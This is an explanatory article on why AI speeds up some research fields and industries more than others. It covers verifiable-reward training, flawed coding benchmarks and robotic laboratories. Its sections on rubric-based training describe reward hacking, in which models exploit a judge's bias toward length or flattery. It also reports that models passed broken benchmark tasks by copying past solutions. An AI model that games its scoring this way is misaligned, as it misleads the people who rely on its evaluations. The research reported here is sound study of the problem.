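# How unevenly AI automation spreads across research fields and industries

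## What does it mean for automation to spread unevenly?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends it to work that people used to do by thinking, such as writing software, proving theorems or planning experiments. This transfer has gone much further in some fields and industries than in others. The AI company Anthropic says its model Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code its engineers merge. But researchers testing whether a cancer treatment works still wait years for living systems to respond. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, contrasts these two cases in a Korea Times column titled *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*.

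A domain is a field of research or an industry with its own tasks, tools and tests of success, such as particle physics or retailing. AI speeds up some domains much more than others. The reasons for this gap, and whether it will last, matter a good deal for forecasting AI's effects on science and the economy.

### Four kinds of unevenness

"Uneven" can describe four quantities that are easy to confuse. Capability is what AI systems can do in a domain when someone sets them a task. Adoption is how widely people in the domain use them. Research speed is how much faster the domain gains new knowledge. Output is how much more the domain produces, whether medicines, cars or scans read.

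In radiology, anyone who looked only at AI's capability would probably have guessed wrong about jobs. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, wrote in 2025 that he knew of no task at which human radiologists beat AI, and that the profession had adopted AI enthusiastically. The number of radiologists kept growing anyway. This is one hedged remark about one profession, and a headcount doesn't measure research speed or output, so the larger workforce could be reading far more scans or about the same number.

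Adoption can also lag far behind capability. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories, as Narayanan notes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay in his newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Advances in research may also not bring matching gains in output, since production can require far more money. By the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation, which Mukunda cites, the Los Alamos laboratory, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost. The plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent.

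### The research cycle

Research in most domains is a feedback loop. Someone proposes something (a molecule, a conjecture, a change to a program), tests it, measures the result and uses the measurement to revise the proposal. The cycle time is the time from a proposal to its measured result. The Wright brothers tried as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Their rival Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful, but he based his design on models that did not scale up, and his aircraft fell into the Potomac. Mukunda sees the Wrights' success as a case where constant correction mattered more than resources.

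The loop closes when the cycle can run without a person. Software generates the proposal, a machine carries out the test, an instrument or a checking program scores the result, and the score determines the next attempt. The cycle time then no longer depends on anyone's working hours or reading speed. A closed loop can still be slow if the test itself takes a long time, as when a wheat plant needs a season to grow.

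How much of the cycle has AI taken over? The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) answers with a scale of five levels:

- L0: people do everything.
- L1: people lead, and AI helps with limited tasks such as searching the literature.
- L2: AI carries out substantial pieces of work, and people verify them.
- L3: AI coordinates most of a project, and people supervise and deal with exceptions.
- L4: AI takes research from question to report and needs no person for routine progress, though institutions may still oversee and audit it.

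The survey treats L4 as an upper bound that no system has reached. It puts even The AI Scientist, which generates ideas, writes code, runs experiments and drafts the paper, at L2, because people must still judge whether the results are valid and new. A system's level depends much less on how many steps it automates than on whether someone has to check each important step before the work can continue. L4 is also a much stricter standard than a closed loop, which can automate one narrow job, such as making a piece of code run faster, while people still choose the question and decide whether the answer matters.

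Automation is uneven within the research cycle as well as between domains. According to the survey, AI has made literature search, drafting and coding comparatively easy to speed up, but validating work, rejecting weak ideas, handling exceptions and giving final sign-off have been harder to speed up.

### Why one slow task limits the whole

Suppose a project takes ten months: six for reading, coding and analysis, and four for an experiment that AI cannot speed up. If AI did the six months' work instantly, the project would take four months, making it 10/4 = 2.5 times faster. That is the largest gain possible unless the experiment also gets shorter. If AI did the six months' work ten times faster instead, the project would take 4.6 months and the gain would be about 2.2 times. In general, if AI removes a share *s* of a project's time and the rest does not change, the project runs at most 1/(1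 − *s*) times faster. Removing 90 percent of the time therefore allows a tenfold gain, and removing 99 percent allows a hundredfold gain.

The experiment in this example is a bottleneck, a necessary task that stays slow and so limits the speed of the whole process. Computer engineers calculate this limit with Amdahl's law. Mukunda reports that researchers at Anthropic have concluded that speeding up one part of a process tends to move the bottleneck elsewhere, and expect this to hold even for AI that improves itself.

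The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that the rest does not change. Better planning might make half of the experimental work unnecessary, which would shorten the project to two months, a fivefold gain. But if people need an extra month to check what the AI produced, the project takes five months and the gain drops to twofold. Mukunda grants that intelligence may improve the hit rate of experiments on living systems, but he does not think it can eliminate the wait. Economists use formal models of bottlenecks to try to settle how far one kind of work can substitute for another.

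### Fast and gradual takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI that helps human researchers to AI that far exceeds them. A fast takeoff lasts months to a few years, a gradual one lasts decades, and one of about ten years falls in between. These terms describe how long the transition takes, not when it starts, so someone could expect a gradual takeoff that has already begun or a fast one that is still thirty years away.

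Unevenness matters for takeoff because AI research is itself one of the domains that AI could speed up. If AI speeds up AI research, the better AI that results may speed it up again, creating a self-reinforcing loop. Fast progress in this one domain might then be enough for a fast takeoff, even if most other domains lag behind. The opposing argument is that AI research has its own bottlenecks, and that research in other domains and the wider economy will have to wait for things that thinking does not supply. Mukunda's examples are a power grid and a supply chain.

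### Baumol on services that lag

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) explains uneven progress by dividing the economy into two kinds of activity. Output per hour of work rises year after year in progressive activities, but only now and then in nonprogressive ones. Baumol traced the difference to the part that labour plays. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours of work went into it, so manufacturers can keep cutting the hours. In teaching or live music, the labour is more or less the product. A half-hour performance of a horn quintet takes two and a half hours of work, and audiences would not want the players to do it in less.

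In Baumol's model, productivity grows at a rate *r* in the progressive sector and stays constant in the nonprogressive sector. Workers can change jobs, so wages in the two sectors rise together, and he assumes they rise at *r*. In the progressive sector, productivity growth offsets wage growth, so the cost of a unit of output stays constant, while in the nonprogressive sector it grows at *r* without limit. At 2 percent a year, the cost of the quintet relative to the air conditioner doubles about every 35 years, even though the musicians play as well as before.

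The outcome depends on demand. If buyers won't pay the price, the nonprogressive activity shrinks and may almost vanish, as Baumol thought had already happened to stately homes. If society keeps the two outputs in a fixed ratio, workers have to move into the nonprogressive sector. With a constant workforce, the economy's growth rate is then *r*/(1 + *K*e^(*rt*)), where *r* is the progressive sector's constant rate of productivity growth, *t* is the time elapsed and *K* is the starting ratio of nonprogressive to progressive workers. If the two sectors start with equal numbers of workers and *r* is 2 percent, the economy's growth rate falls from 1 percent at the start to about 0.67 percent after 35 years and about 0.4 percent after 70, when four in five workers are in the nonprogressive sector.

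Baumol did not document his examples in the paper. Four decades later, Nordhaus (2008) tested the idea in *Baumol's Diseases*, using data on American industries from 1948 to 2001. Technologically stagnant sectors had rising relative prices and falling relative output, and their growing share tended to lower overall productivity growth.

The argument is weak where it assumes that an activity's nature fixes which side of the divide it falls on. Baumol called the divide a matter of degree and pointed out that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, with very large gains in productivity. People who expect AI to raise productivity in teaching as recordings did in music are assuming that it can provide a similar substitute for live teaching.

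### Moravec on what machines find hard

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers fairly easily, but that it is very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. In a 1998 article in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, he compared advancing computer performance to water rising over a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century.

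Moravec's explanation was that natural selection had worked on the senses and movement for about a billion years, but on abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at the institute Epoch AI, finds this important but incomplete, because evolution will have refined an old skill much only if doing it better also improved survival or reproduction. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) suggests as a rough test that if the best people far outperform the typical person after the same training, evolution probably did little to refine the skill, and machines should catch up early. He therefore expected AI to automate the abstract parts of science, software engineering and substantial parts of senior management before car repair, plumbing or surgery, though he called this picture speculative.

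Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox is nearly worthless as a guide. He writes in AI as Normal Technology that nobody has tested it, and that it seems to hold because of which tasks AI researchers find interesting. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as picking hit songs. Once those tasks are excluded, the remaining ones will inevitably show a pattern in which what is easy for people is hard for machines. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of a skill machines could not master, until deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) transformed it around 2012.

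He also offers a different reason why AI does well at chess and less well at law. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that way. Law lacks a verifier, a procedure that scores an attempt. AI's success at software fits Erdil's ordering, but it doesn't show which explanation is right, because programming is both a recent skill in evolutionary terms and one where tests give quick answers.

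### Nelson on why some know-how advances

The economist Richard Nelson (2002) studied unevenness in human learning. In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, a working paper that *Research Policy* published in 2003, he asked why computing and parts of medicine had advanced spectacularly while schooling and business management seemed to have improved little in a century.

Money is part of Nelson's explanation. Drug companies see little profit in treating certain tropical diseases, and public funds have not filled the gap. But many problems remain unsolved even though solving them would be valuable. When he wrote, medicine had cures for Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but none for breast or prostate cancer, a difference that lack of demand can hardly explain. The strength of the underlying science is a more likely explanation. In earlier work, Nelson and Edward Wolff had found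 that industries based on vigorous sciences advance faster, though this leaves open why those sciences are vigorous.

So he reversed the direction of causation. Where people can run well-defined experiments on a practice and get "sharp and reliable feedback", they can build a science that helps explain it. For this to work, engineers must be able to take the technology out of daily use and test it in a laboratory, wind tunnel or pilot plant. Its performance there has to predict its performance outside, and other people have to be able to repeat the result and build on it.

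Ships' crews learned that limes prevent scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamins, because a lime is a definite thing and swallowing the juice is hard to get wrong. It is harder to learn whether a teaching method works. Its success in one classroom may depend on the teacher, the other children and what happens at home, and nobody can write down exactly what the treatment was. The lasting effects may also take years to appear. Nelson stressed that none of this is a criticism of the quality of education researchers.

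He and Daniel Sarewitz later put the contrast into three rules, which Hill lists in *Three rules for technological fixes*. Research is most likely to solve a social problem when a technology itself embodies the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution, when people can judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria, and when a standardized technical core already exists to improve on. Vaccination meets all three. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, the vaccine began over two centuries ago in trial and error guided by folk wisdom, and people have improved on it since.

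People can change these conditions to some extent. Factory owners broke skilled work into routines and then mechanized it, which let engineers experiment on the machines in ways that had been impossible in the old workshop. Schools could do some of the same by standardizing lessons, although Nelson doubted that most people would want them to standardize much.

Nelson called the paper "very preliminary", and he argues from cases more than he tests anything. Breast cancer treatments are physical, yet doctors still could not get persuasive evidence about which of them worked, so a practice can evidently be slow to improve without being as social and hard to specify as teaching. Nelson and Erdil differ most on management. Erdil counts large parts of it among the early candidates for automation, though he expects severe shortages of data there. Nelson groups it with education among the fields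 that hardly advance, because nobody can specify what a management practice consists of or separate its effect from everything else going on in the firm. The two claims can both be true, since a machine might match today's managers without anyone learning how to manage better. But a machine that has to learn management by trial and error would get the same unclear feedback that people do.

Mukunda claims that AI gets used first where feedback is fastest and clearest, which closely resembles Nelson's claim about human intelligence. Mukunda includes coding, mathematics and weather forecasting among these areas, but not curing cancer. Feedback also matters for AI in a way that Nelson had no reason to consider, because developers train their models on tasks that a program can score.

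## Why does AI improve fastest at work that can be checked automatically?

Large language models, the programs behind most current AI systems, first learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, which mostly makes them good imitators. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, gets a score for each one and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The score can come from a program that, for example, runs tests on code or compares an answer with an answer key. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training with scores like these. Its reward is a fixed number of points for a correct answer and zero for anything else. By the end of 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was describing the method as the new major stage of training (quoted in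 Willison, 2025).

### How a score becomes a skill

In group relative policy optimization, a common version of the method, one round of training goes like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task.
2. A verifier scores each attempt.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive result become more probable and attempts with a negative result less probable.

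If the model makes eight attempts and gets one right, the average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +2.65 for the correct attempt and −0.38 for each wrong one. Training on these values makes the model somewhat more likely to reason as it did in the correct attempt.

If all eight attempts are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often on hard tasks. With a 1 percent success rate, the chance that eight attempts include at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8 percent, and it takes 69 attempts to get even odds of at least one success. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that automatic checks usually give less noisy scores than human preferences do, but successes may be so rare that the main difficulty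 is finding any.

Very easy tasks have the same problem in reverse, because nearly every attempt is correct. The most useful tasks are those the model sometimes solves. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the developers had a model attempt each science or mathematics question 16 times, then discarded the questions it never solved and those it solved more than 75 percent of the time. A question the model solves 1 percent of the time has an 85 percent chance of being discarded under this rule.

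Partial credit gives a model much more to learn from. If a task has ten independent parts and the model gets each one right 63 percent of the time, it gets all ten right only about 1 percent of the time. With pass-or-fail scoring, all eight attempts in most groups of eight would fail, and the model would learn nothing from them because their scores are identical. If the verifier counts correct parts instead, all eight attempts receive the same score only about once in 40,000 groups. The drawback is that partial credit can reward worthless work, such as a program with nine correct parts and one error that stops it from running.

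Training this way requires a great many scores. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small models for 200 rounds, with 512 tasks per round and 16 attempts per task. That makes about 1.6 million attempts, far more than people could grade by hand for one experiment.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, generalizes from this. He argues that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions:

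- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
- Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
- Low noise: the score follows the solution's real quality closely.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem.

The problem of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons meets all five conditions. Google's AlphaEvolve worked on it by proposing solutions, scoring them and building on the best. A new diet fails badly on speed, since anyone can propose one in a sentence but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

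In *Verifiability*, Karpathy gives a shorter list of what an AI needs to practise a task. The environment must be resettable (the AI can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). Wei's list has no equivalent of resettability. Negotiation isn't resettable, because nobody can rerun last week's meeting with a client. Karpathy has since said, in a talk quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, that an AI's skill at a task also depends on what AI laboratories choose to include in training, which is partly a commercial decision.

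Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also observes that hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular. This leaves few of them for comparison, which makes the record much less convincing than it looks. Narayanan criticized Moravec's paradox for a similar selection problem.

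Alperen Keles gives a counterexample to the simplest form of the law. Prime factorization is trivial to check, since anyone can multiply the factors together, but a wrong answer gives no information about how wrong it is. He thinks training therefore needs "verifiable progress". Keles concedes that a model could learn to carry out the known factoring algorithm step by step, but he doesn't count that as learning to see patterns in the problem. His example refutes the claim that easy checking is enough by itself. It is much weaker evidence against Wei's full list of conditions, because factorization fails the fifth one.

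### When attempts are too poor to rank

Whether a task gives a useful training signal depends on the model as well as the task. On the same ten-part task, a weaker model that gets each part right only 30 percent of the time completes the whole task about six times in a million, so anyone grading pass or fail would probably conclude that there is nothing to train on. At 63 percent per part the success rate is 1 percent, and at 90 percent it is 35 percent. As the underlying skill improves steadily, the pass rate stays near zero for a long time and then jumps.

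So a task can look impossible to train on when the real trouble is the quality of the attempts. If early models fail every part, even a detailed checklist gives them all the same score, and nobody looking at their output would have much reason to think that the checklist might work later. The questions that Seed1.5-VL's developers discarded because the model never solved them could be good training material for a better model. (Some may simply have had wrong answer keys.)

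I̶t would be a mistake to apply this to everything that now seems uncheckable.

Attempts to reproduce a published experiment become easier to check as they improve, because the requirements are known in advance. Improvement helps less with checking a choice of research direction, because even a good proposal may take years to show its value.

### Software tests that fail correct work

Software is the standard example of checkable work, but its checks are less reliable than their reputation suggests. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The AI gets a project's code and a description of a bug, and its fix must pass tests that the AI can't see. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

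OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests demanded particular details of implementation. One imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working repair with another name would fail.
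- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.
- The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

The 59.4 percent figure applies only to the problems OpenAI picked because models often failed them. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 percent, that were extremely hard or impossible to pass fairly. The best score had reached 80.9 percent, close to the remaining 84 percent. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem texts from memory.

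OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4 percent) and that human engineers found 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a separate audit of the full set classified 15 to 24 percent of the cases as unsolvable.

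Even by the lower of OpenAI's two counts of broken tasks, only 72.6 percent of the tasks were sound, so a model that passed 80.3 percent must have passed some broken ones. Some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete repairs. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that this copying had already led the ranking firm Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark.

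Errors like these may not hurt training very much if they fall at random, but they are a much more serious problem if a model can learn to trigger them. Suppose accepted answers get a reward of 1 and rejected answers get 0, and a verifier accepts wrong answers at a rate ρ₀ and rejects right ones at a rate ρ₁. The average reward is then 1 − ρ₁ for a right answer and ρ₀ for a wrong one, so random errors shrink the gap between them from 1 to 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. With ρ₀ at 5 percent and ρ₁ at 30 percent, the gap is 0.65, which still favours right answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used estimated error rates to correct the training signal, which improved results with both artificial and real verifier errors.

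### Judges that a model can learn to please

Most professional work has no test suite, but developers can have a second language model judge the work, often with a rubric (a checklist of what a good answer should contain). A formula in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the judge's score into true quality, bias and random error. Random error tends to average out over many attempts, but bias, such as a preference for long answers or flattery, does not. A model can raise its score by exploiting this bias, which researchers call reward hacking.

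Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested training models with rubrics in medicine and science. For each question, a strong language model turned a reference answer into 7 to 20 criteria, labeled from "essential" to "optional", with some covering common pitfalls. The model in training wrote 16 answers per question, and a judge model scored them against the criteria. The best version's relative gains over training on a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating were up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

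The HealthBench result needs some caution, because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. A model that had learned to please GPT-4o-mini would therefore look better than it was. (The multiple-choice result is much less open to this objection.)

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model as the judge, then had three leading models from different companies re-mark the answers. Every 25 rounds, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three outside judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. GPT-4o-mini typically erred by giving full credit to answers that met only half of a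 two-part criterion or were merely on the right topic.

A better judge solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the outside judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, probably because these are easier to list than all the ways an answer might go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, and their outside judges were also AI models, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

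*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes an easy partial remedy, which is to remove a random part of the rubric in each round of training so that the model can't tune its answers to a fixed checklist. On questions unlike those in training, this raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3 percent on one benchmark and 7 percent on another. But the method can't penalize faults that the full rubric leaves out.

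### Does skill carry over to work that nobody can check?

Karpathy expects AI to improve at tasks that can't be checked automatically only by imitation or by generalizing from other tasks, and he says "fingers crossed" about generalization. If training on mathematics also made models better at judgment and writing, which fields advance would depend far less on whether their work can be checked.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this with a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained copies on 5,000 prompts each and changed only the prompts and the source of the score. Some copies did mathematics with an automatic check. Others held open-ended conversations, scored by a reward model, which is a model that has learned from people's preferences and sees no answer key. Scores are in percent:

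| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Harder mathematics (AIME) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Half mathematics, half conversation, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 |

Training on mathematics improved conversation about half as much as training on conversation did. More surprisingly, conversation training improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on automatically checked mathematics did, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Wei's law. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correctness from people's preferences. The gains on checkable tasks were also largely in place after 1,000 prompts, so this short training may mostly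 have brought out abilities the model already had. The automatic check kept its advantage on the hardest problems, which are closer to what matters for research.

Cheng and colleagues found less consistent transfer. They trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many tasks outside mathematics and coding, one improved while the other got worse. Their explanation is that training shifts a model's preferences among strategies it already has. Suppose a model uses strategy A 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent, and training rewards A and B equally but not C. Under their idealized assumptions, C disappears while A and B keep their relative shares, so B rises to 30/80, or 37.5 percent. The model then does better on new tasks that need B but can no longer do those that need C.

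The same experiments also offer evidence on whether training adds new abilities at all. In the most common pattern, a trained model solved more problems than the original on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, as if it had lost some rare but useful approaches. In one of the exceptions, a planning puzzle called BoxNet, training raised Qwen's first-attempt success from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and its success within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent. In a separate comparison, about 13 percent of the trained Qwen model's answers used an approach missing from 16 samples of the original model's answers to the same question, though 16 samples could easily miss a rare approach.

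Transfer looks more dependable between tasks that make similar demands. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), training on 1,700 expert-built coding tasks improved results on six outside coding benchmarks, four of which came out after the training data was collected. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports a gain between less similar tasks. Its proposed explanation is that long office and coding projects both require breaking up a goal and checking intermediate steps, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

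### How much verifiability can people build?

A good deal of work can be made easier to check. Wei notes that preparation can help a lot. With an answer key, checking a mathematics problem takes only a quick comparison, and a thorough set of tests saves someone from reading code line by line. When there is no verifier but a good answer exists, *RLPR* (2025) uses the probability that the model gives to that reference answer as the reward. Developers can also combine methods. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites an experiment in which automatic checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better together than either did alone.

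Building these checks mainly takes expert labour. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' comparisons, models trained with AI-written rubrics scored 35.9 percent on HealthBench when the AI writing the rubrics could see a reference answer, and 32 percent when it could not. Models trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8 percent, so experts may not have to write every criterion, but someone still has to supply good reference answers. The checks also need review. Three expert reviews per problem failed to catch the faults in SWE-bench Verified, and Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that a rubric can become a worse guide as a model learns to exploit it. AI is reducing the labour this upkeep takes. OpenAI's agents could inspect code, run tests and investigate suspicious tasks, although human reviewers still found more faults.

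Two limits are harder to overcome with money. One is the time it takes for results to appear, as in Wei's diet example. The other is disagreement about what counts as good. Keles doubts that any two people would write exactly the same tests for the same software system, because each has to decide what the system is for. Mathematics has a milder form of this problem, because a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the theorem expresses what the mathematician meant.

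## What does it take to close the loop in a laboratory?

An experiment takes at least as long as its slowest physical step, such as a chemical reaction or the growth of cells. Suppose a software test takes 10 seconds. One machine can run 8,640 a day, and 1,000 machines can run 8.64 million. Now suppose a biological test, or assay, takes two weeks on a standard plastic plate with 384 small wells. If every well gives one result, the plate yields about 27 results a day, and the 1,000 machines yield about 315,000 times as many.

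A laboratory can close much of this gap by running more plates at once. Robots at Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, or about 314,000 a day, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* That is only 28 times fewer than the software team.

But running more plates doesn't add rounds when each result guides the next attempt. A two-week assay still allows only 26 rounds a year, while the 10-second test allows more than three million. Running experiments in parallel helps much more when someone can list the candidates in advance.

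### How a self-driving laboratory works

A self-driving laboratory uses software, robots and instruments to close the research loop around physical experiments. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks set up one in which the language model GPT-5 chose the experiments. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes six rounds of work there over six months.

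The goal was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria and keep the contents, called lysate. Mixed with DNA for the desired protein and with salts, sugars and other ingredients, the lysate produces the protein. The test protein glows green, so a machine can tell from the brightness how much has formed. A round went like this:

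1. GPT-5 designed plates of reactions and chose the ingredients and volumes for each one.
2. A checking program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out.
3. Robotic arms moved the plates between machines that dispensed the liquids.
4. The plates incubated at 30°C, usually for 20 hours.
5. A plate reader measured the glow, and software returned the results to GPT-5.

After 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures, the best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram. The best published recipe had cost $698, so the saving was 40 percent. (Smith and colleagues also give a larger total of 36,000 mixtures for the whole six months.)

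The laboratory tested only 78 mixtures on each of these 384-well plates, because it made four copies of every mixture and used the other wells for reference samples and controls. The copies were necessary because physical measurements are noisy. In the first round, the yields of identical mixtures could vary by more than 40 percent (the standard deviation divided by the average). At 40 percent, the difference between two mixtures with four copies each has a standard error of 28 percent, so a real improvement of 20 percent would be easy to miss. Staff cut the typical variation to 17 percent by diluting some stock solutions to make them easier to dispense and changing others that were forming solid particles. To get the same precision by averaging alone, they would have needed about 5.5 times as many copies.

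The project completed six rounds in six months. The 20-hour reaction did not set this pace, since more than 200 incubations could have run back to back in that time. The first round alone took 146 plates. Between rounds, staff bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, switched to a different DNA design and improved how they prepared lysate. The last three rounds took only two months in total.

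People did more than the phrase "self-driving" suggests. Smith and colleagues write that human work in the experiments was mostly preparing, loading and unloading materials. But Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the robots' procedures, tested stock solutions by hand and decided which data GPT-5 would receive.

It is also unclear how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90 percent of the earlier recipe's cost. The new recipe uses about a sixth less lysate and two-fifths less DNA, but those amounts were standard in the laboratory's procedure, so that part of the saving did not come from GPT-5's search. Most of the rest came from a 27 percent higher yield, and roughly $20 a gram came from a cheaper mix of the other ingredients. Yields jumped in the fourth round, just after staff had improved the DNA and lysate, given GPT-5 internet access and analysis tools, and shown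 it the paper with the record recipe. Because these changes were made together, the results don't show how much each one contributed.

GPT-5 was a reliable designer, at least after the checking program had filtered its work. Only two of the 480 plates had basic flaws. In one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, and every well contained only two sugars. Predicting which designs would do well was much harder. In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored the designs before the robots ran them. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in two later rounds without scoring.

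Even a precise measurement may not capture what matters. The robots' quick test in the small wells of plates was a rough guide to the final result, which staff measured by hand in 2-millilitre tubes. The best recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the wells, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture there. Of the six leading recipes, the one with the highest yield in the wells came fifth on cost in the tubes, though the well measurements had large errors. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the leading recipes on twelve other proteins, it produced six of them in amounts visible on a standard laboratory gel.

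### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, ran into a more serious measurement problem. It makes inorganic powders, mainly oxides and phosphates, that calculations predict to be stable. For each target compound, a model trained on published work proposes up to five recipes, and a second model proposes a temperature. Robots weigh and mix the starting powders, heat them in one of four furnaces, grind the product and measure it with X-rays. The X-rays produce a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged, and software compares this with the pattern expected from the target. If the target makes up less than half of the product, another program uses the failed result to propose a new recipe.

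The original report, from late 2023, claimed that 17 days of work at 21 experiments a day had produced 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Chemistry World reported that Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon raised what he called "very serious problems" with the analysis. He and others then reviewed all the claimed compounds, including two that had needed human help. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that none was new.

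Leeman and colleagues' main objection is that the calculations assume each element has its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real materials, two similar elements often share the same positions at random, and chemists already knew many of these disordered versions. The ordered and disordered forms can give nearly the same X-ray pattern. By their count, about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. They argue that a chemist claiming a new material has to rule out known materials that would explain the same pattern, and that automated analysis was not yet reliable enough to do this.

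In 2026, the A-Lab's team, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, published an *Author Correction* to their 2023 paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. They say they had meant that the materials were new to the laboratory's prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". They also re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, while the other four were inconclusive. The corrected paper therefore reports 36 successes from 57 targets.

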